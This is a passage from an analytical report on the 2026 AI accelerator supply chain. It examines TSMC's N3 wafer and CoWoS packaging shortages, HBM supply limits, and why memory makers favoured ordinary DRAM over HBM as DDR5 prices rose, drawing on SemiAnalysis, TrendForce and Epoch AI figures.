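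Two of TSMC's usual practices made the shortage of space worse. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process at a planned level, and it reserves its land in Taiwan for the newest process, which has to be close to its researchers. In 2026 that process was N2, whose annual capacity TSMC planned to more than double in 2027. TSMC was also closing two old fabs that used smaller wafers, partly to make room for leading-edge work.

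In April TSMC broke with its usual practice and announced three new N3 fabs, and in October it added a fourth. These were its plans as of 15 October, according to 张:

| Fab | Progress | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building finished, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Announced in October | First half of 2028 |
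| Japan, second fab | On schedule | 2028 |

None of these fabs could help in 2026. TSMC had finished the Arizona fab's building by January 2026, but the fab will take at least another year and a half to reach volume production. Output continues to ramp up after volume production begins, so most of the extra wafers from the two 2028 fabs will probably arrive in 2029 or later.

A shortage of tools can also cause delays. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. By October it described the supply of tools as tight, but said it had prepared by working with suppliers well in advance. Lithography machines are among the hardest tools to obtain, and memory makers need them too.

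These plans are large by TSMC's standards. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that the company's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. An analyst on the July call recalled a company chart showing combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei replied that the plan was now bigger but gave no number.

TSMC's customers could not easily switch to Samsung or Intel, which also make advanced logic chips, although Samsung had won orders for some of Tesla's AI chips. Wei said in January that designers need two to three years to prepare a product for a new process and another one to two years to reach volume production. A company that left TSMC because of the 2026 shortage would therefore get few chips from its new supplier before 2029. In October TSMC was discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, the chip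 factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX, on the condition that TSMC run the fab.

### Phone wafers as a reserve

New fabs would come too late to help in 2026, so one customer could get more N3 wafers that year only if another gave some up or TSMC got more from its existing lines. Phone companies were the most likely to give up wafers. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that these companies had ordered chips expecting sales to grow by a few per cent. But rising memory prices were making phones more expensive, and there were already signs that sales would fall by a little over 10%.

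They calculated how many accelerators TSMC could make if it moved some of the 437,000 phone wafers to AI. The last two columns of the table show their results divided by the number of wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubins | or extra TPU v7s | Rubins per wafer | TPU v7s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 4.6 | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 6.4 | 13.7 |

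The two Rubin figures differ only because of rounding. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, the smaller transfer would yield 0.14 million, which rounds to 0.1 million.

Even 6.4 Rubins per wafer is surprisingly low. The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer of diameter d, if each die has area A, is approximately:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and an 800 mm² die, the formula gives about 65 dies. Each Rubin needs two, so a wafer without defects would supply 32 Rubins. An output of 6.4 Rubins per wafer means that only about 13 of the 65 dies end up in a finished product. This is a yield of 20%, and 13 is fewer than the dozens that Epoch AI assumes.

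The estimate may also set aside wafers for the Vera processors and switches that go with each Rubin, but that would probably explain only part of the difference. At a 60% yield, a wafer would supply 19 or 20 Rubins, so the companion chips would have to take up two-thirds of the wafers to bring the average per wafer down to 6.4. Unless Rubin's early yields were very poor, 0.7 million therefore looks too low. If all 109,250 wafers went to GPU dies at a 60% yield, TSMC could make about 2.1 million Rubins.

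Counting wafers avoids this uncertainty. AI already had at least 630,000 N3 wafers in 2026, so moving a quarter of the phone wafers to AI would have increased its supply by at most about a sixth. That would have helped, but it is much less than AI's expected growth in 2027. TSMC can also make this shift only once, because if AI takes 86% of N3 wafers in 2027, few will be left to move from phones and other processors. Every extra Rubin would also have needed eight stacks of HBM4, which were scarce too.

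Phone companies may not have released as many wafers as the fall in phone sales suggests. TSMC mostly makes chips for expensive phones, whose buyers are less sensitive to the price of memory. In January Wei said he had seen no change in these customers' behaviour. In April he described the phone and PC markets as a little softer but said high-end phones were still doing better. TSMC's revenue from phones, calculated from their share of its total revenue, was $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and between $8.8 billion and $9.8 billion in each of the next three quarters. These figures cover all processes and vary with the season, but they don't suggest that phone companies gave up a large part of their orders.

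### Packaging stayed tight

Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the shortage of CoWoS packaging was easing, as TSMC matched its packaging lines to its N3 supply and some customers turned to other firms. Nvidia had used Amkor for H200 accelerators intended for China, and Amazon and Google were adopting EMIB, Intel's packaging method, to different degrees.

TSMC sounded more worried over the following months. In April Wei called advanced packaging capacity "very tight also". In July, when an analyst asked about competition from Intel, he said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's packaging method because it would help TSMC sell more wafers.

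If N3 wafers alone had limited output, more packaging from Intel would not have helped TSMC sell more wafers. Wei's answer implies that at least some customers were short of packaging before they were short of wafers. He had a reason to exaggerate, though, because he was reassuring investors about a competitor. But by July the evidence no longer supported the claim that packaging was easing.

Matching packaging capacity to expected wafer output leaves little to spare if output is higher than expected, as it may have been in 2026. TSMC raised its forecast of revenue growth for the year from close to 30% in January to about 44% in October. Larger packages also require more packaging capacity, even for the same number of accelerators. According to 张, TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the size of the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and was developing versions nine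 and fourteen times that size. The printable area is 858 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 of the current packages, 9 of the next size and 5 of the largest.

Money did not seem to be the main obstacle. TSMC set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital spending for packaging, testing, mask-making and similar work, and it said it could move funds between wafer fabs and packaging when either became a bottleneck. In July Wei said testing equipment had also run short, because some customers' chips needed much more testing than before.

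### What TSMC said in October

On 15 October 2026 TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply and that it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박. The company had counted only the demand it considered realistic after examining cloud companies' finances, spending plans and data-centre construction, and had sent its own teams to check power supplies and building sites in the United States. Wei was less certain in another account of the call, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). He said the gap was still large, but that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

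The checks matter because customers often ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their order. Wei made the same point in July, when he said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC's own estimate of demand is therefore more informative than the sum of its customers' requests. TSMC has never published the size of the gap between demand and supply. When an analyst suggested in July that demand for N3 and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply, Wei said only that the gap was "very big".

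TSMC's spending is better evidence that it believes its own forecast. It raised its planned spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, partly because tools had become more expensive, and kept that range in October. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach $60 billion it would have to spend another $19.4 billion in the last three months of the year, compared with $15.7 billion in its highest quarter of 2026 so far.

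## How two shortages set the number of accelerators

Every accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. The number of accelerators the industry can finish is therefore the smallest of three results:

- logic supply ÷ logic per accelerator
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per accelerator
- packaging supply ÷ packaging per accelerator

The binding constraint is the input whose supply is enough for the fewest accelerators. Output rises only when the supply of that input grows, and only until another input runs short. Adding more of any other input doesn't raise output, however expensive or scarce it is.

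### Three meanings of "second bottleneck"

Suppose the industry has enough logic for 100 accelerators and enough packaging for 130. The table shows three possible levels of HBM supply, and how output changes if suppliers add enough logic, HBM or both for ten more accelerators.

| HBM is | Enough HBM for | Output now | With more logic | With more HBM | With more of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
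| Next to bind | 105 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 110 |
| Equally binding | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Scarce but not limiting | 130 | 100 | 110 | 100 | 110 |

An analyst could reasonably call HBM the second bottleneck in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. If HBM is the next constraint to bind, half of the extra logic is useful. If the two are equally binding, a company that pays to relieve only one shortage gets no extra accelerators. In the last case, HBM may still be expensive and sold out, for example because customers are stockpiling it, but more HBM would not increase the number of accelerators.

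Chiam and colleagues expected customers to need more HBM "quickly" once they had more logic. HBM would therefore be the next constraint, with little spare supply, though they did not estimate how much.

The rule is exact only for one company making one product. Suppose company A has enough logic for 70 accelerators and enough HBM for 50, while company B has enough logic for 30 and enough HBM for 50. Together they have enough of both for 100 accelerators, but they make only 80, 50 at A and 30 at B. A needs more HBM and B needs more logic, so both shortages reduce output at the same time. B could sell its spare HBM to A only if its contracts allowed it and the memory suited A's product.

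Patel said that Nvidia placed firm orders for logic wafers much earlier than Google or Amazon did, and that it had $90 billion of long-term contracts by March 2026. When Google asked TSMC for more wafers, he said, TSMC could offer perhaps 5% to 10% more for 2026. Google could not get enough TPUs made, so it had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs. Patel described part of this account as his own reconstruction from supply-chain data, so the details are uncertain.

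Rubin needs N3 wafers and HBM4, while Blackwell needs N5 wafers and HBM3E, so a shortage of HBM4 limits production of Rubin but not Blackwell.

### The memory for 0.7 million more Rubins

In SemiAnalysis's phone scenario, TSMC moves a quarter of its 2026 phone wafers to AI and makes about 0.7 million more Rubins. The following calculation, which is not SemiAnalysis's own, uses the firm's figures to estimate how much spare HBM the industry would have needed.

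Each Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, or 2,304 gigabits, so the extra 0.7 million need about 1,600 million gigabits. Chiam and colleagues say that 27,690 million gigabits is nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, so total demand is about 35,000 million gigabits. The extra Rubins would therefore raise HBM demand by nearly 5%.

The extra HBM would have a small effect on the rest of the memory market. The same 27,690 million gigabits is about 7% of all DRAM demand, so the extra HBM is about 0.4%. At a trade ratio of three to four DRAM bits per HBM bit, making it would displace 1.2% to 1.6% of the world's DRAM bits.

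The number of wafers needed is also modest. The Rubins would contain 67 million DRAM dies. At about 123 mm² each, the size implied by Micron's figures, roughly 515 dies fit on a wafer. If two-thirds of the dies end up in working stacks, memory makers need 196,000 wafers over the year, or about 16,000 a month. Samsung alone planned to raise its monthly HBM output by about 80,000 wafers during 2026, to around 250,000, according to a Korean press report cited in TrendForce News' *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025).

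Patel's figures provide a partial check. He said a gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Rubins takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. At that ratio, the 109,250 phone wafers in the scenario would need 338,000 DRAM wafers, not 196,000.

Ordinary memory probably accounts for the difference. Rubin racks have one Vera host processor for every two GPUs, and Chiam and colleagues list 1,536 GB of memory per Vera. For 0.7 million Rubins, that is 538 million GB, which would take another 131,000 wafers at a trade ratio of four or 174,000 at a ratio of three. This brings the total to between 327,000 and 370,000 wafers, a range that includes Patel's figure. Patel runs the firm that produced the phone scenario, so the agreement shows that the firm's numbers are consistent but doesn't independently confirm them.

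It also shows that HBM is only part of an accelerator's demand for DRAM wafers. With the memory Nvidia planned in March, the host processors would need almost as many wafers as the HBM. By August Nvidia had decided to halve the host processors' memory, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026).

The result depends heavily on the number of Rubins. At a 60% yield, the same phone wafers would supply about 2.1 million GPUs instead of 0.7 million. Those GPUs would raise HBM demand 14% above what the industry expected to use in 2026 and would displace 3.7% to 4.9% of all DRAM bits. Finding that much extra HBM within a year would be far harder than finding the 5% needed for 0.7 million GPUs.

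### Most of the silicon is memory

Micron says memory makes up around 90% of the silicon in a two-GPU package, a figure Tom's Hardware also reported. This might suggest that memory is bound to be the tighter constraint.

The HBM takes up more silicon than the logic but uses a smaller share of its supply, because the world makes far more DRAM wafers than N3 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped about 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the 109,250 wafers in the phone scenario are about 7% of a year's N3 output, while the HBM to go with them displaces less than 2% of DRAM output.

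Spending on each component doesn't show which one limits accelerator production either. Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for 60% of what the four largest US accelerator designers spent on chip components in 2025, and logic for 13%. A shortage of logic could still limit the number of accelerators, even though it accounts for a much smaller share of spending.

### What a fall in phone and PC sales would release

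Phones and PCs use both N3 wafers and DRAM, so a drop in their sales could in principle relieve both shortages. Chiam and colleagues calculated how many bits of DRAM three different drops in sales would free. The last three columns of the table convert those bits to HBM. The number of Rubins is based on their HBM and excludes the Vera processors' memory.

| Fall in consumer shipments | Bits freed (million gigabits) | Share of DRAM demand | HBM at 3:1, as share of HBM demand | HBM at 4:1, as share of HBM demand | Enough for this many Rubins |
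|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% | 11% | 8% | 1.2–1.6 million |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% | 27% | 20% | 3.0–4.0 million |
| 50% | 55,390 | 14% | 53% | 40% | 6.0–8.0 million |

Even after conversion to HBM, the DRAM wafers freed by a 25% fall in consumer shipments would supply several times what 0.7 million Rubins need. A fall of 4% to 6% would free enough wafers, and Chiam and colleagues already expected a fall of 10% to 15%.

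The table probably overstates the effect of a given fall in sales. It treats freed memory as proportional to lost shipments, which assumes that each unsold device would have had an average amount. Patel expected the lost sales to be mainly of cheap and mid-range phones, which have less memory. He said that if phone sales halved, the memory released would be less than half of what phones use.

SemiAnalysis was also unsure how large the fall would be. The report's main forecast was a 10% to 15% fall in consumer shipments, but a day later Patel said annual phone sales might drop from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a fall of 27%. The report's forecast also covers PCs and other devices, so both figures could be right, but only if PC sales hold up very well.

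### Why HBM could still run short

If 0.7 million more Rubins need such a small share of the world's DRAM, a wafer shortage alone cannot explain why their memory would be hard to get. Several other reasons are possible.

One limit on HBM supply is the equipment that turns DRAM wafers into HBM wafers. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, called the tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs) the main bottleneck in this conversion. A factory needs etching machines to cut the holes and deposition and plating machines to fill them with metal. It also has to grind each wafer on a temporary carrier until the TSVs are exposed, and add tiny solder bumps to both sides. Every die in a stack except the top one needs TSVs, so the industry often states HBM capacity as the number of wafers that can go through these steps.

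TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) puts SK hynix's capacity by that measure at 150,000 wafers a month in late 2025. TrendForce News' *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) puts its total DRAM capacity at around 550,000 wafers a month in mid-2026. SK hynix could not turn most of its wafers into HBM without more tools, even if phone companies stopped buying memory.

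The machines that bond the dies into stacks can also be a constraint. Until late 2024, SK hynix bought all its main bonding machines from one supplier, Hanmi. Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories in April 2025, after SK hynix placed a large order with a competing supplier. Patel and colleagues thought that if the dispute had continued, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping HBM within months, if not weeks.

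A lack of equipment explains a delay better than it explains a lasting shortage. The extra Rubins would need 16,000 wafers a month, about a tenth of SK hynix's TSV capacity in late 2025, and all three manufacturers were expanding. In June 2026, amid worries about HBM4 delays, SK hynix ordered about 15 bonding machines at roughly 3 billion won (about $2 million) each. The order cost very little compared with a memory factory.

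Speed was a more specific problem for HBM4, because a full-speed Rubin needs about 10.7 gigabits per second from every connection and can't use slower stacks. If a third of otherwise working stacks are too slow, the manufacturer has to make 50% more stacks to fill the same order. Nvidia can recover some of this loss by selling slower versions of Rubin. TrendForce gives a range of 8 to 11.7 gigabits per second per connection for Rubin's memory. At 8 gigabits per second, eight stacks would supply about 16 TB per second.

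In February 2026, memory makers were mass-producing HBM4 that Nvidia had not yet approved. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* blamed the delay mainly on the specifications for Nvidia's Rubin. In mid-February, TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) predicted that all three memory makers would complete Nvidia's tests by the second quarter and that no single supplier could meet Rubin's needs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early June that all three had passed.

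Meanwhile, Rubin fell behind schedule. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026 from 29% to 22%. It attributed the delay to HBM4 testing, new networking chips, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. Memory can therefore contribute to an accelerator's delay even when there are plenty of DRAM wafers.

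TrendForce raised Blackwell's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments from 61% to 71%, but lowered its growth forecast for those shipments only from 26.8% to about 26%. The shift to Blackwell did not save much HBM, because the newest Blackwell, the B300, also has 288 GB of memory. It moved demand to HBM3E, which suppliers had more experience making, and from N3 to N5 wafers.

Contracts made it difficult to obtain more HBM at short notice. Suppliers and customers agree HBM prices a year at a time, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026), and TrendForce (2026) reported in January that SK hynix had already secured its HBM contracts. A designer that obtained extra logic wafers in the spring would have had to find unsold HBM or pay a memory maker enough to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM, which had become about as profitable as HBM. Contracts can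 leave HBM with a company that has too little logic to use it, although they do not reduce the total supply.

Chiam and colleagues believed that Samsung had already planned for phone and PC shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and they expected that the other large suppliers had made similar plans. If so, a fall of that size would free no additional wafers, because the manufacturers had already assigned them to servers or HBM. If shipments fell by 25% and the plans allowed for 15%, only the last 10 points would free any wafers. At a trade ratio of three, those wafers would add about 11% to HBM supply, and server makers would be competing for the same memory.

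For a 5% increase in HBM within 2026, these reasons together are more convincing than a lack of wafers. Wafers matter more for a bigger increase. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. If HBM takes about 22% of DRAM wafers in 2026 and the trade ratio stays at three, that growth requires another 11% to 13% of the 2026 wafer total. In August TrendForce named the general DRAM shortage as one of two limits on HBM supply in 2027. The other was uncertainty over when HBM4E would pass its tests and reach good yields.

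There is also evidence that HBM was not especially short at the start of 2026. On 4 February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described supply and demand as converging because of delays to new AI chips and a build-up of inventory. A delay to Rubin leaves HBM4 suppliers with fewer immediate orders, so HBM supply could have been adequate in the first months of the year and scarce once Rubin production rose.

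### Who used the supply in 2025

Epoch AI initially estimated that in 2025, the year before the N3 shortage, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory had been the main bottlenecks.

A later version of the model puts the four companies' shares in 2025 at about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. It also shows their share of CoWoS capacity falling from 99% in the first quarter of 2025 to 84% in the last, after TSMC had added many packaging lines. Their share of HBM rose from around two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

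Epoch AI started with the number of accelerators each company sold, inferred mostly from revenue. It added chips that were unfinished, in stock or blocked by export controls, and shifted each part back to when the manufacturer would have used it. It then multiplied the number of chips by the logic, HBM and packaging in each, allowing for failures, and divided the results by estimates of total supply. It estimated logic and HBM supply from sales, and packaging supply from analysts' reports of capacity.

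Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the annual totals are more reliable than those for single quarters. The 97% figure for HBM is especially sensitive to assumptions about Nvidia's year-end inventory. Other estimates broadly agree on the annual shares. TrendForce's figures for the four companies add up to 95% of HBM spending in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 90%.

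The gap between HBM and logic is far too large for these errors to explain, but it is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it appears. Accelerators are the main use for HBM, so their designers would buy most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by sales, which exclude unsold stacks and unused production capacity. CoWoS supply, by contrast, is an estimate of capacity, so a 99% share does suggest that the packaging lines were full.

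The four companies' share of HBM rose both because they bought much more of it and because US export controls removed most Chinese buyers from the market at the end of 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in that December alone.

Nvidia reported holding $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. About $1.4 billion of this was HBM not yet put into accelerators, based on Epoch AI's middle assumptions about how much of the total was for data-centre GPUs and how much of that was HBM. This is about an eighth of the HBM market in the last quarter of 2025. The stock could be a precaution against a shortage, but it fits TrendForce's account of a build-up and suggests that Nvidia was not using every stack as soon as it arrived.

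### Why logic came first in 2026

The 12% for 2025 is consistent with SemiAnalysis naming logic first in 2026. Epoch AI measured accelerators alone as a share of all the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60% covers only N3 and also includes host processors and network chips.

Demand also moved from N5 to N3. Epoch AI's estimates imply that accelerators used around 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025, most of them N5. Even if N3 output in 2026 stayed at the level SemiAnalysis estimated for the last quarter of 2025, AI's share would be about 900,000 wafers, in addition to the N5 wafers for Blackwell. TSMC could not redirect N5 capacity to N3 quickly enough to keep up.

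Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes logic as a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025, because accelerator designers could outbid other customers for existing wafers instead of waiting for new factories. TSMC did give AI companies more of its output, though it does not simply sell to the highest bidder. Taking wafers from other customers becomes less useful as AI's share grows. When accelerators use a tenth of the wafers, their designers can double their supply by taking about a ninth of everyone else's, but at 60% they cannot double it even if they take all the rest.

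Packaging may have remained a constraint too. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce projection that the CoWoS capacity shortfall would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, and concludes that HBM had become the binding constraint. But packaging would still be short under that projection, so HBM would be the binding constraint only if its shortfall were larger. C.C. Wei's remark in July that packaging was limiting TSMC's customers suggests that HBM was not the binding constraint for all of them.

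By the end of 2025, accelerator designers had almost no other HBM customers left to outbid. To get much more HBM, they needed memory makers to take wafers from ordinary DRAM, which still used more than three-quarters of the total. That depended on whether Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had a reason to switch.

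## Why memory makers did not simply move more wafers to HBM

For most of the AI boom, a memory maker earned more from a wafer of HBM than from a wafer of DDR5. In early 2026 this reversed, because ordinary DRAM became much more expensive while annual contracts largely fixed the price of HBM. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron still had to supply the HBM they had promised, but they had little reason to make more.

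### When a wafer of HBM earns more

A wafer holds fewer good bits as HBM than as DDR5, so each bit has to sell for more. If m is the price of a bit of HBM divided by the price of a bit of DDR5, and R is the trade ratio, a wafer of HBM brings in m ÷ R times as much revenue. HBM also costs more to finish, because it needs base dies, stacking and extra testing. It is the more profitable product when:

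m > R × (1 + s)

Here s is the extra cost of finishing a wafer's worth of HBM, as a fraction of the revenue from a wafer of DDR5.

Suppose HBM sells for five times as much per bit as DDR5 and the trade ratio is three. The table starts with revenue of 100 per DDR5 wafer and uses illustrative costs of 40 to process any wafer and another 20 to finish the HBM. DDR5 prices then double while the HBM price stays fixed.

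| | Revenue | Cost | Profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 wafer, before | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| HBM wafer, before | 167 | 60 | 107 | 64% |
| DDR5 wafer, after | 200 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| HBM wafer, after | 167 | 60 | 107 | 64% |

At first, HBM is the better choice if its price is more than 3.6 times that of DDR5, and it is 5 times. When the price of DDR5 doubles, the multiple falls to 2.5, below the new threshold of 3.3. HBM buyers would then have to pay 32% more to make the manufacturer indifferent between the two. If the trade ratio were four, as SemiAnalysis expects for HBM4, they would have to pay 76% more.

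A manufacturer with a limited number of wafers should compare profit per wafer, because profit margins can be misleading. Before the price change, the two margins are almost the same, but the HBM wafer earns nearly 80% more profit.

### DRAM prices in 2026

Nvidia opened talks about its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power than suppliers. The first prices agreed for HBM3E were well below those of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Suppliers gained bargaining power in the third quarter, as cloud companies built up stocks of DDR5 for their servers. Suppliers renegotiated some HBM contracts, and in December TrendForce expected HBM3E prices to rise slightly in 2026. But by August 2026, TrendForce expected the average price of all HBM to fall slightly for the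 year.

Buyers and suppliers renegotiate most ordinary DRAM prices every quarter, so these rose much faster. On 2 February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised its forecast for the first-quarter increase from 55–60% to 90–95%, a record. The final figure was 93–98%, according to TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn*. TrendForce forecast increases of 58–63% for the second quarter in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and 13–18% for the third, according to TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). Together, these increases would bring contract prices to 3.4–3.8 times their level at the end of 2025.

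The true increase may be larger. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short October news item that also cites TrendForce, reports rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third.

The DRAM industry took in $97 billion in the first quarter and about $155 billion in the second. The second-quarter total follows from Samsung's revenue of $60.98 billion, which was 39.4% of the market according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the third quarter from the research firm Counterpoint.

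SemiAnalysis's figures imply demand of about 396 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, including 35 billion of HBM. TrendForce puts the average HBM price for the year at $1.67 per gigabit (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). The table combines these numbers, assuming equal shipments in every quarter and a constant HBM price. The row for late 2025 is calculated by reversing the first-quarter price rise.

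| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM, per gigabit | HBM price multiple | Revenue of an HBM wafer relative to ordinary DRAM, at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $0.47 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | $0.91 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Q2 2026 | $1.55 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Q3 2026 | $2.06 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These estimates are rough because shipments probably rose during the year, which would make the later DRAM price estimates too high, and because "ordinary DRAM" covers everything from phone memory to expensive server modules. However, the implied price increases of about 70% in the second quarter and 32% in the third fall between the two sets of reported figures, and the errors would have to be enormous to bring the multiple back to three.

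The timing also matches what analysts wrote. In October 2025 TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E from the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). In March Chiam and colleagues wrote that DDR margins had nearly matched or even passed those on contracted HBM. They concluded that customers wanting extra HBM would probably have to pay more than their contract prices.

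In June, TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reported that HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing roughly three times as much to make. This agrees with the table's second-quarter multiple of 1.1. *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) described a smaller change in July, with DDR5 margins still approaching those of HBM. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because HBM would have a much lower margin than conventional DRAM if it cost three times as much to make and sold for about the same price.

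The companies' results fit the view that conventional DRAM had become the better business. In the second quarter, DRAM revenue rose by 63.4% at Samsung and by 37.9% at SK hynix, whose shipments had the highest proportion of HBM. Samsung also increased its shipments more, so prices do not explain the whole difference. But *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* (Han, 2026) attributes SK hynix's slower growth in conventional DRAM to its focus on HBM.

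### HBM at five times the price of DDR5

TrendForce's *HBM Prices to Increase by 5–10% in 2025* (May 2024) put the price of HBM at about five times that of DDR5. TrendForce still estimated a multiple of more than four in the second quarter of 2025, but that December it expected the multiple to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. When Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that HBM "already sells for about five times the price of DDR5 per bit", it was therefore using a figure that was reasonable in 2024 but probably out of date.

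A DDR5 price in the Tom's Hardware article itself rules out a multiple of five. The article lists a 32 GB kit at around $392 that month, or $1.53 per gigabit. HBM at five times that price would have cost more than $7.50 per gigabit, over four times TrendForce's average for the year. The retail price of a kit includes the module and the shop's margin, but these cannot account for such a large difference.

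In 2024 HBM sold for five times as much per bit as DDR5, which gave manufacturers a good reason to move wafers to HBM even though many stacks failed. TrendForce put HBM3E yields at only 40% to 60% that May. If half the output fails and each die is twice the size of its DDR5 equivalent, it takes about four wafers of HBM to produce as many bits as one wafer of DDR5. At five times the price per bit, a wafer of HBM still brings in about 25% more revenue than a wafer of DDR5.

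Some analysts were slow to notice that this incentive was disappearing. In January 2026, Jishnu and Ansari (2026) wrote in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM's "meaningfully higher margins" were encouraging manufacturers to favour it over ordinary memory. They also cited forecasts that Samsung's average price for conventional DRAM would rise by 116% in 2026 and its HBM price by 8%. If those forecasts are right, the ratio of HBM's price to that of conventional DRAM would halve within a year.

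### Why HBM production still grew

Manufacturers nevertheless made more HBM in 2026. TrendForce estimates that HBM's share of the three companies' DRAM wafers will rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. Chiam and colleagues say HBM was taking most of the industry's new wafer capacity.

Existing commitments explain much of why memory makers did not move more wafers to HBM. Wang reported that Samsung and SK hynix were keeping the HBM volumes they had already promised while giving additional or flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory.

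Manufacturers also have to consider how making more DDR5 would affect prices. At the table's third-quarter prices, moving a wafer from HBM to ordinary DRAM would increase revenue by about 70% of a DDR5 wafer's revenue, but the added supply would lower the price of all the ordinary DRAM already being sold. If each 1% of extra supply cut the price by more than about 0.7%, the industry would lose revenue. A company with a third of the market would bear only a third of the loss from lower prices, so it would lose revenue only if each 1% of extra supply cut the price by more than about 2%.

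Such a large effect is possible. Counterpoint estimates that DRAM shipments in the third quarter were only about 4% higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 369% higher, so the average price per bit was about four and a half times as high. Demand had clearly increased, but buyers also seem to have cut their purchases very little as prices rose. This gives manufacturers a motive to keep making HBM at a lower return, though it does not prove they planned output this way.

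There is some evidence that memory makers were not deliberately holding back ordinary DRAM. TrendForce reported in February that manufacturers were converting production lines from NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, to DRAM. Samsung had announced such a change at its Korean factories in November 2025, according to Contrary Research.

### Prices for 2027

On 28 October, SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company had agreed 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, which would significantly narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). A higher HBM price narrows the gap only if HBM is the less profitable of the two, so Kim's statement supports SemiAnalysis's account from March.

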